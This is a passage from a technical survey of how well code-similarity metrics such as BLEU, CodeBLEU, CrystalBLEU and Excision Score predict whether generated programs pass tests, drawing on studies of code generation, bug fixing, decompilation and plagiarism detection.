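| Returns `true` or `false` | no | 33/36 | 28/35 | 23/34 | 21/33 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Uses a counting loop | yes | 44/60 | 34/59 | 25/58 | 20/57 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

(These are hand calculations, and CrystalBLEU uses the 14-entry list from the addition example.)

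The wrong method would fail any test that expects a position, but it is mostly a shortened copy of the reference. The correct method has 60 tokens and the reference has 45, and the extra tokens lower all four of the correct method's precisions. All three methods use the same variable names. If the correct method used different ones, its score would be even lower.

To find out how often this happens, researchers score many generated programs against their references, run tests on the programs, and check whether those that pass score higher. Tests give no partial credit, so they are a harder standard for a similarity metric than programmers' ratings.

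### Codex on HumanEval

In an early comparison from 2021, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for Codex's solutions to the HumanEval problems and plotted the scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately for each problem. The two distributions overlapped considerably. Any solution that fails a test must behave differently from the reference on some input, so they concluded that a rise in BLEU may not mean that more programs work. Their published plots cover four randomly chosen problems and give no single figure for how well BLEU separates the two groups.

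*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) reports a similar result for a model with 137 billion parameters. Across tasks, it finds little correlation between the share of the model's programs that are correct and the programs' average BLEU. One explanation it gives is that equivalent programs can use different names. This evidence is less direct than a comparison of programs within each task, because an easy task may have many different solutions. Its average BLEU could then be low even if BLEU perfectly separated that task's correct programs from its incorrect ones.

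Zhou and colleagues later used Kendall's coefficient to measure the agreement between each metric's scores and the test results for a newer Codex model's answers to HumanEval in four programming languages. They compared only answers to the same problem, and a pair counts only if one program passes all the tests and the other doesn't.

| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
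| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 | 0.046 | 0.391 | 0.118 |
| ChrF | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

BLEU's coefficients mean that the working program had the higher score in 74% of pairs for Java and 56% for C++, when ties are left out. CrystalBLEU's figure for C++ is 52%, hardly better than guessing.

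CrystalBLEU's filter did not improve agreement with test results. CrystalBLEU's coefficient is lower than BLEU's in all four languages, although only slightly in Java and Python. This is expected, because the filter removes overlap between unrelated programs, and here both programs attempt the same task. CodeBLEU's coefficient is slightly higher than BLEU's in three languages, but with Spearman's coefficient, BLEU scores higher than both CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU in every language.

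The figures for Java and C++ differ so much that no single figure here can be quoted as the agreement between BLEU and correctness, even though the problems were the same in both languages and the same model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues had to take the Java, C++ and JavaScript reference solutions from a different collection than the generated programs, and differences in how those references are written may have had some effect.

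Researchers still use these Codex programs as test data. *MATCH* (2025) introduces a neural metric trained on HumanEval's pass-or-fail labels and evaluates it on Codex's outputs. Codex is now old and weak, so its mistakes may not be typical of current systems. Three studies from 2026 use other models and other kinds of code.

### Decompiled C programs

Näumann and colleagues avoided hand-written tests by borrowing a method from compiler testing. They used a tool called Csmith to generate 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum from its intermediate values. They compiled every program both without optimization (O0) and with heavy optimization (O3), then had LLM Compiler, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, decompile the results. They recompiled and ran the model's output, and counted a translation as correct if its checksum matched the original.

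The similarity scores measure how closely the assembly code (the readable form of machine code) of the recompiled program matches the original assembly code. The table shows the mean scores of correct and incorrect translations, and Pearson's correlation between the score and the result, where a pass is 1 and a failure is 0.

| Level | Metric | Correct | Incorrect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
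| O0 | BLEU, 1-grams only | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| O0 | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| O0 | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| O3 | BLEU, 1-grams only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| O3 | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| O3 | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

At O0, the scores did not predict whether a translation was correct, and 1-gram BLEU was slightly higher for the incorrect translations. Programs often failed with scores above 0.9 and often worked with scores below 0.7.

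At O3, CodeBLEU scores contained some information about correctness, though far too little to replace running the program. If the scores of correct and incorrect translations each follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.35 means that a correct translation outscores an incorrect one about 72% of the time. The corresponding figure for BLEU is 61%. Näumann and colleagues describe BLEU's correlation with correctness as negligible, but that description is too strong for CodeBLEU at O3. It is unclear what CodeBLEU's structural components measured, because neither CodeXGLUE's code nor the codebleu package supports assembly language, and the paper doesn't explain how this was handled.

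The correlations cover only translations that compiled, which were 566 of the 1,024 at O0 and 919 at O3. (The paper's detailed table appears to swap the two counts of compilation errors, since the totals come to 1,024 only if they are switched back.) Leaving out the worst failures narrows the range of quality and probably lowers the correlations. But a compiler detects those failures anyway, so the remaining programs are the ones for which a score would be useful.

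The study used one model in a single run, and random programs from Csmith don't look much like code that people write. Because the study compared assembly code, the compiler could also change the text after the model had finished. The results are strong evidence against using BLEU to check decompilers, but weaker evidence about ordinary code generation.

### Concurrent Java programs

A concurrent program has several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and may share data. The threads' relative timing varies from run to run, so a faulty program can pass a test by luck. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write Java programs for 115 concurrency problems, 43 from a textbook and 72 variants. They checked the programs with Java Pathfinder, a tool that systematically tries the possible orders in which the threads can run, within limits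 on time and depth. It can find race conditions, in which threads access the same data without proper coordination, and deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever.

Such faults can be very small. Suppose a thread should release a lock with `lock.unlock()` but calls `lock.lock()` again. The lock is never released, and other threads that need it wait forever. The syntax tree and the data flow are the same in both versions, because only the name of the called method differs. Huang and colleagues computed CodeBLEU from just these two components because they were more interested in logic than in matching text. Their version of the metric would give the correct and faulty code the same score.

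The correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, but their scores overlapped substantially with those of the incorrect programs. Each model's average score agrees better with its test results, though there are large exceptions. The table shows six of the 23 models, with one program per problem.

| Model | Programs that passed, of 115 | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 | 0.579 |
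| WizardCoder 33B | 48 | 0.458 |
| Phi-4 14B | 39 | 0.532 |
| Zephyr 7B | 4 | 0.531 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.503 |

Zephyr's average is well above WizardCoder's, although WizardCoder solved twelve times as many problems. Across all 23 models, the Pearson correlation between CodeBLEU and the number of passing programs is 0.72. Much of this correlation comes from the four strongest models, which have both high pass rates and high scores. Without them, it falls to about 0.44.

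### Arduino programs

*PCEVAL* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) tested models on 50 school-level projects for the Arduino, a small circuit board that controls lights, motors and sensors. The models wrote code for a given circuit, and a simulator checked whether the circuit then behaved as required. In one task the model received an abstract list of connections, and in another it received the physical layout of the wires.

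With the list of connections, GPT-4.1's working programs averaged 0.53 on CodeBLEU and its failing ones 0.52. With the physical layout, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. Song and colleagues suggest that wrong pin numbers may explain these small gaps. If an LED is connected to pin 13 and the program switches pin 12, the LED stays dark, but only one number in the code is wrong, and this affects only CodeBLEU's two token-based components.

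In this comparison of 11 models, no model's failing programs had a higher average CodeBLEU score than its working programs on either task. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1, and for the other models working programs scored 0.04 to 0.22 higher. CodeBLEU therefore seems related to success here, but the averages don't show how much the scores of individual working and failing programs overlap. Part of the gap may also come from differences between projects. Complex projects have longer programs, which models get wrong more often and which may match a reference less closely. A metric could then score failing programs lower on average without distinguishing working from failing programs for the same project.

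### Why a metric can rank systems but not programs

Naik's study of ten language models shows how much the results for systems can differ from those for single programs. The next table shows how many of the 45 possible pairs of models each metric's average score puts in the wrong order, judged by the models' test results.

| Metric | Wrong order on HumanEval | Wrong order on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1 | 6 |
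| CodeBLEU | 6 | 4 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0 | 4 |

On HumanEval, CrystalBLEU ranked the ten models in the same order as the tests did, though it often gave individual programs a score of 0. On MBPP, it tied two models that both averaged 0.000. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that CodeBLEU broadly agreed with functional correctness when comparing whole models.

For single programs, Naik correlated only other similarity measures with the test results. The correlation was 0.16 for CodeBERTScore and 0.19 for edit similarity. These correlations are statistically significant because the sample contains thousands of programs, but they are too weak to be much use for deciding whether a particular program works.

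Averaging explains the difference. Suppose working programs have a mean BLEU of 0.30 and failing ones 0.25, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.20. A randomly chosen working program would then outscore a randomly chosen failing one only 57% of the time.

Suppose one system passes 80% of 1,000 tasks and another passes 20%. Their average scores should differ by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The standard deviation of this difference is only about 0.009, so the better system nearly always has the higher average. But if the systems pass 52% and 50%, the expected difference is 0.001, and the better system scores higher only 54% of the time. The ten models in Naik's study passed between 2% and 67% of the HumanEval problems, a range wide enough that even a weak metric can rank most of them correctly.

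A larger test set reduces chance variation, but it doesn't help if one system's code resembles the references more for reasons unrelated to correctness. On MBPP, CodeQwen, a small open model, had the highest average score on all three metrics, even though it passed only 62% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 80%. CodeQwen may have learned to write in the style of the references, as tranX probably did on CoNaLa.

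The Arduino results contain a similar case, in which CodeBLEU ranks the weaker model first even though it gives each model's working programs a higher average score than its failing ones. On the task with the list of connections, Mistral-Small 3 succeeded 46% of the time and o3-mini 68%. Mistral-Small's working programs averaged a CodeBLEU of 0.59 and its failing ones 0.48, compared with 0.50 and 0.43 for o3-mini. Weighting these scores by each model's success rate gives overall averages of about 0.53 for Mistral-Small and 0.48 for o3-mini.

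### Fluent code that is wrong

A metric can give correct code a low score or faulty code a high score, and which error does more damage depends on how the score is used. If a researcher is comparing systems, low scores for correct but unusual solutions put the systems that produce them at a disadvantage. A high score for a faulty program is worse if a developer relies on the score to decide whether the program is safe to use.

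Both errors matter more as systems improve. Weak systems often produce obviously unusable code. In the *CONCUR* study, 103 of Mistral 7B's programs did not compile, and a compiler can reject those without any similarity score. GPT-5 had two compilation errors and Gemini 3 Pro had none. Most faults in their programs were race conditions, deadlocks and unhandled exceptions, in code that otherwise looked reasonable. Such programs can share most of their structure with a correct solution, so they are the hardest for a similarity metric to detect. A strong system can also solve a task differently from the reference, which makes low scores for correct code more likely.

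A strong system also produces fewer faulty programs, so there are fewer for a weak metric to detect among many correct ones. Suppose that 90% of a system's programs work and that the distributions of BLEU are the same as before. If a developer discards the lowest-scoring tenth, about 14% of the discarded programs are faulty, compared with 10% if programs are discarded at random. Discarding by score removes about six working programs for each faulty one and still leaves most of the faulty ones.

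### Faults that tests miss

Test results are also sometimes wrong, which affects every comparison between them and a metric. The MBPP tasks in Naik's study have only about three tests each. Näumann and colleagues' checksum comes from running a program, so it can miss an error in a branch that never runs.

Huang and colleagues randomly chose 115 of the 829 programs that had passed their automatic check, inspected them by hand, and found 106 (92%) to be correct. In one of the faulty programs, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. Java Pathfinder found no error because the threads never interacted, but the program did not do what the task required.

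Some programs may also have been wrongly marked as failures. The study counted a program as incorrect if Java Pathfinder itself stopped early, even though the program may have had no fault. It also rejected 23 programs for using only one thread. Of these, 19 had a design suited to several threads but never started them. Those 19 did not meet the task's requirements, but a programmer could probably fix them quickly.

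Wrong labels mix correct and incorrect programs, which makes a metric look less accurate than it is. The effect is probably small here. If 8% of the passing programs are faulty and have the same average score as the other faulty programs, the gap in mean score between passing and failing programs shrinks by 8%, for example from 0.050 to 0.046. Errors of this size in the passing group cannot explain why the scores of working and failing programs overlap so much.

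## Scoring edits, copied code and languages without tests

Tests are better evidence of correctness than any similarity score, but someone has to write them, and some of the generated programs have to pass them. Evtikhiev and Sokolov defend similarity scores for cases where there are no tests or none of the programs pass.

### When there are no tests, or nothing passes them

A team that wants a model to write code in its in-house language probably has existing programs but no benchmark. It can use these programs as references and compute BLEU the same day, while building a test set could take months.

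Similarity scores can also help compare small models, which researchers work on because large ones are expensive to train and run. A small model may pass very few tests. If one model solves two of HumanEval's 164 problems and another solves four, the difference could easily be chance. A similarity score uses all 164 outputs, including those that fail the tests.

*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) adds that code under active development is often incomplete or does not compile, and that large test runs can be slow. It cites an evaluation on about 300 tasks from real software projects that took two days, including the time to generate the answers. Another evaluator processed 500 such tasks in an hour, but needed powerful hardware and specially prepared environments.

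Some failing programs are also easier to fix than others. In Evtikhiev and Sokolov's example of removing `None` values from a dictionary, one of two failing lines needs only a small repair and the other is useless. The table gives hand-calculated BLEU scores for both lines and for a third line that works, assuming the reference is `dict((k, v) for k, v in d.items() if v is not None)`.

| Candidate | Result | BLEU |
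|---|---|---|
| `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))` | fails, easy to repair | 0.79 |
| `list(d.values())` | fails, useless | 0 |
| `{k: v for k, v in d.items() if v is not None}` | works | 0.65 |

BLEU ranks the two failing lines correctly, which tests cannot do. But it also scores the broken `print` line above the working one, because the working line uses braces where the reference calls `dict`. Someone choosing a line still needs to know whether it runs and gives the right answer, which a score of 0.79 doesn't show.

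The argument about small models has a similar weakness. Scoring every output helps only if better programs get higher scores even among poor ones, and on CoNaLa, CodeBLEU gave a nearly useless baseline almost the same score as much better systems.

### Bug fixes that are mostly copied

When a model edits a program, its output and the reference both repeat most of the input. The bug-fixing results of Ren and colleagues show how this repetition affects the scores. Judges rated the output from 1 to 5. CodeBERT is a language model trained on code.

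| System | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Exact match | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 90.35 | 80.81 | 3.00% | 1.378 |
| Transformer | 91.40 | 82.16 | 7.01% | 1.545 |
| Transformer with CodeBERT | 92.80 | 83.85 | 17.6% | 2.022 |

The LSTM had a BLEU of 90.35, but only 3% of its outputs matched the reference fix, and the judges gave it an average rating close to the lowest possible. The best text-to-code system had a BLEU of only 26.45 but a higher rating, 3.125. BLEU scores from the two tasks therefore can't be compared with each other.

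BLEU still ranks the three systems in the right order, but its score rises by less than 2.5 points from the worst system to the best, while the share of exact matches grows almost sixfold.

Suppose the buggy addition function returns `a - b` and the reference fix returns `a + b`. A model that returns its input unchanged produces candidate A, which scores 0.82 on BLEU and 0.95 on equal-weight CodeBLEU. In a longer function with the same bug, the unchanged code would score even higher. Gruzinov and colleagues show that BLEU, ChrF and edit similarity all approach 1 as the unchanged part grows, however wrong the edit is. They also cite an earlier study of updating facts in text, in which copying the source unchanged scored 77.4 on ROUGE.

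CrystalBLEU's filter does little to lower the score of a copy of the input, because the copy also reproduces names and expressions specific to that program.

### Excision Score

Excision Score takes the original program, the reference and the candidate, removes the code that all three share, and compares only what remains of the reference and the candidate.

1. Find the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in all three texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
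2. Delete this sequence from each text, which leaves only the places where at least one text differs.
3. Sort the n-grams in these places, from one to four tokens long, into those that each edit added, kept or deleted. Skip any n-gram that joins tokens from two separate places.
4. Compare the candidate's additions, retentions and deletions with the reference's.

For the last two steps, Excision Score uses SARI, a metric from research on simplifying text:

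$$\text{SARI} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F_{\text{add}} + F_{\text{keep}} + P_{\text{del}}\right)$$

F_add is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the added n-grams, and F_keep is the same for the kept ones. P_del is the share of the candidate's deletions that the reference also makes.

In the addition example, the first two steps remove everything except the operator, which is `-` in the original and `+` in the reference. A model that changed nothing scores 0 because it added nothing and kept a token it should have deleted. A model that wrote `a * b` gets some credit for deleting the minus sign but none for adding `*`. BLEU gives both outputs 0.82.

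SARI alone would not have solved the problem. In a long program with a small edit, nearly all the n-grams should stay, so F_keep is close to 1 and an unchanged copy can get a third of the maximum score.

Applying BLEU to what is left after the second step would not work either, because it would ignore the original and so give no credit for agreeing on a deletion. The DiffBLEU metric instead computes BLEU on lists of the changed lines. Gruzinov and colleagues object that it can match a word that one edit inserts with a word that the other deletes. It can also give a high score to two edits that delete the same long passage but replace it with different things.

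An exact search for the longest sequence shared by three texts takes time proportional to the cube of their length. The published version therefore finds the longest sequence the original shares with the reference and the longest it shares with the candidate, then the longest sequence those two results share. This takes quadratic time, but can miss the longest sequence shared by all three texts.

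### How well Excision Score predicts test results

Gruzinov and colleagues had nine models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4, edit programs from two benchmarks. They used 984 buggy snippets in six languages from HumanEvalFix and 105 Python tasks from CanItEdit, which involves broader changes. Each model produced three outputs per task. This gave 26,568 programs for HumanEvalFix, of which 45% passed the tests, and 2,835 for CanItEdit, of which 40% passed.

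The table lists Pearson's correlation between each score and the test result on HumanEvalFix. For the second column, the researchers put the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters in front of all three texts to imitate small edits in long files. The values for the last four metrics are midpoints of published confidence intervals.

| Metric | Original programs | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Excision Score, by token | 0.643 | 0.643 |
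| Excision Score, by line | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| SARI | 0.572 | 0.549 |
| BLEU | 0.513 | 0.445 |
| Edit similarity | 0.513 | 0.397 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.502 | 0.464 |
| ChrF | 0.487 | 0.438 |

If the scores of passing and failing programs were normally distributed, a passing program would outscore a failing one about 88% of the time with the token version of Excision Score and 80% of the time with BLEU. Both figures are higher than those for code written from scratch, probably because there are fewer ways to fix a small bug than to write a function.

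Part of Excision Score's advantage may come from comparing outputs across tasks. A wrong edit to a long program gets a higher BLEU score than an equally wrong edit to a short one, which lowers BLEU's correlation when the researchers combine all tasks. Outputs for the same task start from the same program, so the text they share should hardly change their order. The advantage could therefore be smaller for someone choosing between several fixes to the same bug.

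The result also depends on the size of the edit. The reference fixes in HumanEvalFix change about 5% of the original program, compared with 21% in CanItEdit. The metrics did not differ significantly on CanItEdit. The study did not test CrystalBLEU.

Excision Score still compares the output with one reference, so a correct fix that returns `b + a` loses points if the reference returns `a + b`.

### Copied code

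Plagiarism detection aims to measure similarity. A student who copies the addition function and breaks it by typing a minus sign has still copied it, so a high score for candidate A is correct.

Ebrahim and Joy tested five code metrics on two sets of Java programs. ConPlag, the contest dataset that comes with and without templates, has 911 pairs of solutions to 21 problems, and 251 of the pairs are plagiarized. IRPlag has 460 pairs for seven introductory exercises. Of these, 365 are plagiarized, and the people who made the copies deliberately disguised them.

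For comparison, Ebrahim and Joy ran two dedicated plagiarism detectors. JPlag searches for long matching stretches of tokens, and Dolos compares fingerprints taken from syntax trees. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plagiarized pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-plagiarized one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Raw code | Comments, extra spaces and imports removed |
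|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 0.850 | 0.879 |
| Dolos | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| JPlag | 0.777 | 0.777 |

(The two tools clean up the code themselves, so their results don't change.)

On raw code, CodeBLEU reached 0.837 and RUBY 0.822. TSED and CodeBERTScore did worst. CodeBERTScore scored nearly every pair above 0.99 and cut off programs after 512 tokens. These totals count every ConPlag pair twice, once in each version, so they depend mostly on contest code.

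The next table shows the AUROC for six levels of disguise. For the two metrics, it uses the cleaned-up code.

| Level | What the copier changed | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | Dolos | JPlag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | comments and layout | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 2 | names | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| 3 | declarations | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.887 |
| 4 | division into functions | 0.775 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.739 |
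| 5 | loops and conditions | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.650 |
| 6 | decision logic | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.514 |

Renaming does little to hide copied code, although it removed most of candidate B's BLEU score. A renamed copy scores lower than an exact one but usually still has more in common with the original than an independent solution does. Splitting or merging functions hides copying much better, and at level 6 JPlag performs close to chance.

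CodeBLEU's tree match detected plagiarism better alone than as part of the full score. On the raw code of the template-free version of ConPlag, its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.839 for the full CodeBLEU score and 0.702 for the data-flow match. The tree match ignores names, so renaming hardly affects it.

CrystalBLEU's filter did not remove enough of the contest templates to replace cleaning by hand. With the other clean-up steps in place, CrystalBLEU's AUROC was 0.779 on the ConPlag version with templates and 0.942 on the version without them. Dolos reached 0.840 on the version with templates, so it is the better choice for code full of boilerplate.

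None of these methods is reliable enough to justify accusing anyone of copying. At level 6, CrystalBLEU's average precision was 0.254, compared with about 0.09 for a random order. Its ranking is therefore better than chance, but a list of suspects would include many innocent pairs. In an ordinary class, where copying is rarer than in these datasets, the share of false alarms would be higher. Ebrahim and Joy recommend CrystalBLEU only for a first selection, followed by a dedicated tool and inspection by the instructor.

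### Driving scenarios in a small language

Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, has few public examples and no standard test suite. Bauerfeind and colleagues computed BLEU, ChrF, edit similarity and CrystalBLEU with k = 500. They also measured the compilation rate, which is the share of scripts that Scenic accepts as valid, and the generation rate, which is the share from which the simulator can produce a scene.

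Neither check compares the scene with the description. A script that contains only comments counts as correctly compiled, and a script for an empty road can generate a working simulation even if the task was to show an overtaking truck. The ranking by generation rate was therefore misleading. Of the five models that experts rated, the smallest, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, had the highest rate at 83%, although its scenes often left out important elements. GPT-4o, which the experts preferred, had a rate of 70%.

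| Measure | Pearson with expert scores | Spearman with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Generation rate | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Compilation rate | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Edit similarity | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Edit similarity and compilation combined | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The combined measure in the last row is the harmonic mean of edit similarity and the compilation rate. GPT-4o scored 64.9 and 86.7 on these, which gives 74.2. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so scripts made only of comments would no longer score well.

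Bauerfeind and colleagues recommend this measure for comparing models, but the evidence is weak. With five models, a Spearman coefficient of 0.90 means that the measure swapped two neighbors in the experts' ranking. It placed the small Qwen model above Claude Sonnet 4, which the experts preferred. The researchers also tried several combinations on the same five models, so the best one may have come out ahead by chance.

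Their results for different prompts show that edit similarity can rank a worse prompt higher when nearly all the scripts fail. With a plain request and no examples, none of GPT-4o's 30 scripts compiled, and their edit similarity averaged 0.24. With step-by-step instructions, 23% compiled and 10% produced a simulation, but edit similarity fell to 0.20.

### CodeBLEU as a secondary figure

Evtikhiev and Sokolov list 13 code generation systems and studies from 2016 to 2022. Ten reported BLEU, and only four ran the generated code. Several papers from 2026 put test results first and add CodeBLEU for extra detail.

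One of these is *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, which introduces CallerGen, a family of small models that learn to write a function from the code that calls it. The paper treats pass@k as the main measure and describes the trends in CodeBLEU as broadly consistent with it, but the two disagree about some important comparisons. These are results on 263 Python functions from real projects:

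| Model | pass@1 | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 32.55% | 41.07 |
| CallerGen, 0.5 billion parameters | 22.81% | 41.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 20.99% | 38.59 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 19.01% | 37.42 |
| PanGu-Coder, 300 million parameters | 11.79% | 38.00 |

GPT-5.2-Codex solved far more tasks than CallerGen but has a slightly lower CodeBLEU score. CallerGen was trained on public Python projects, and the reference functions also come from such projects, so the model may have learned to write in their style. DeepSeek-Coder also solved many more tasks than PanGu-Coder but has a lower CodeBLEU score.

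Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* that pass@1 and CodeBLEU can move in opposite directions. They obfuscated programs, for example by replacing meaningful names, then had seven models restore the code and use it for a further task. On code completion, pass@1 was on average 10.5 percentage points lower with restored code than with the original, but CodeBLEU was 0.05 higher. A researcher using only CodeBLEU would conclude that obfuscating and restoring the code had improved the results. Wen and colleagues recommend relying mainly on execution.

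CodeBLEU can be used to support a claim even when it is a secondary measure. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that their method for translating C++ into Java has a much higher CodeBLEU than older specialized systems and a "competitive" rate of successful execution. They take this as a sign that their method gives the model more complete information about the program's meaning. But a higher CodeBLEU shows only that the translations are closer to the references, and style could also explain that.

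### What to report with a score

The CallerGen paper gives its CodeBLEU weights, 0.25 each, and describes the software as a widely used public implementation. The weights are necessary information but not sufficient, because two public implementations can differ by 16 points on the same pair of programs. To make a score reproducible, a paper has to state:

- the name and version of the scoring software and, for CodeBLEU, of tree-sitter and the grammar
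- the tokenizer, and whether the script removes comments or renames variables
- how the script extracts the program from a model's reply
- which outputs it scores, if the model generates several per task
- whether it pools n-gram counts or averages snippet-level scores, and how it smooths zeros
- the number of references per task and how the script combines them
- for CodeBLEU, the four weights, preferably with the four component scores
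- for CrystalBLEU, k and the corpus, preferably with the list of removed n-grams
- for edits, the score of the unchanged input

The step of extracting code from a model's reply is easy to overlook in a paper. Wen and colleagues' script searches the reply for a marked block of code and uses the whole reply if it finds none. Any explanation around the program then becomes part of the candidate and lowers its BLEU score, even if the code is perfect.

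Scoring the unchanged input takes one extra run of the scoring script. The CodeBLEU paper doesn't report that score, so readers can't tell how much of the LSTM's 90.35 came from fixing bugs and how much from copying.

Publishing a model's outputs lets others rescore them if the original settings were badly chosen. Gruzinov and colleagues released their models' responses with the test results, so anyone can try another metric on the same programs.
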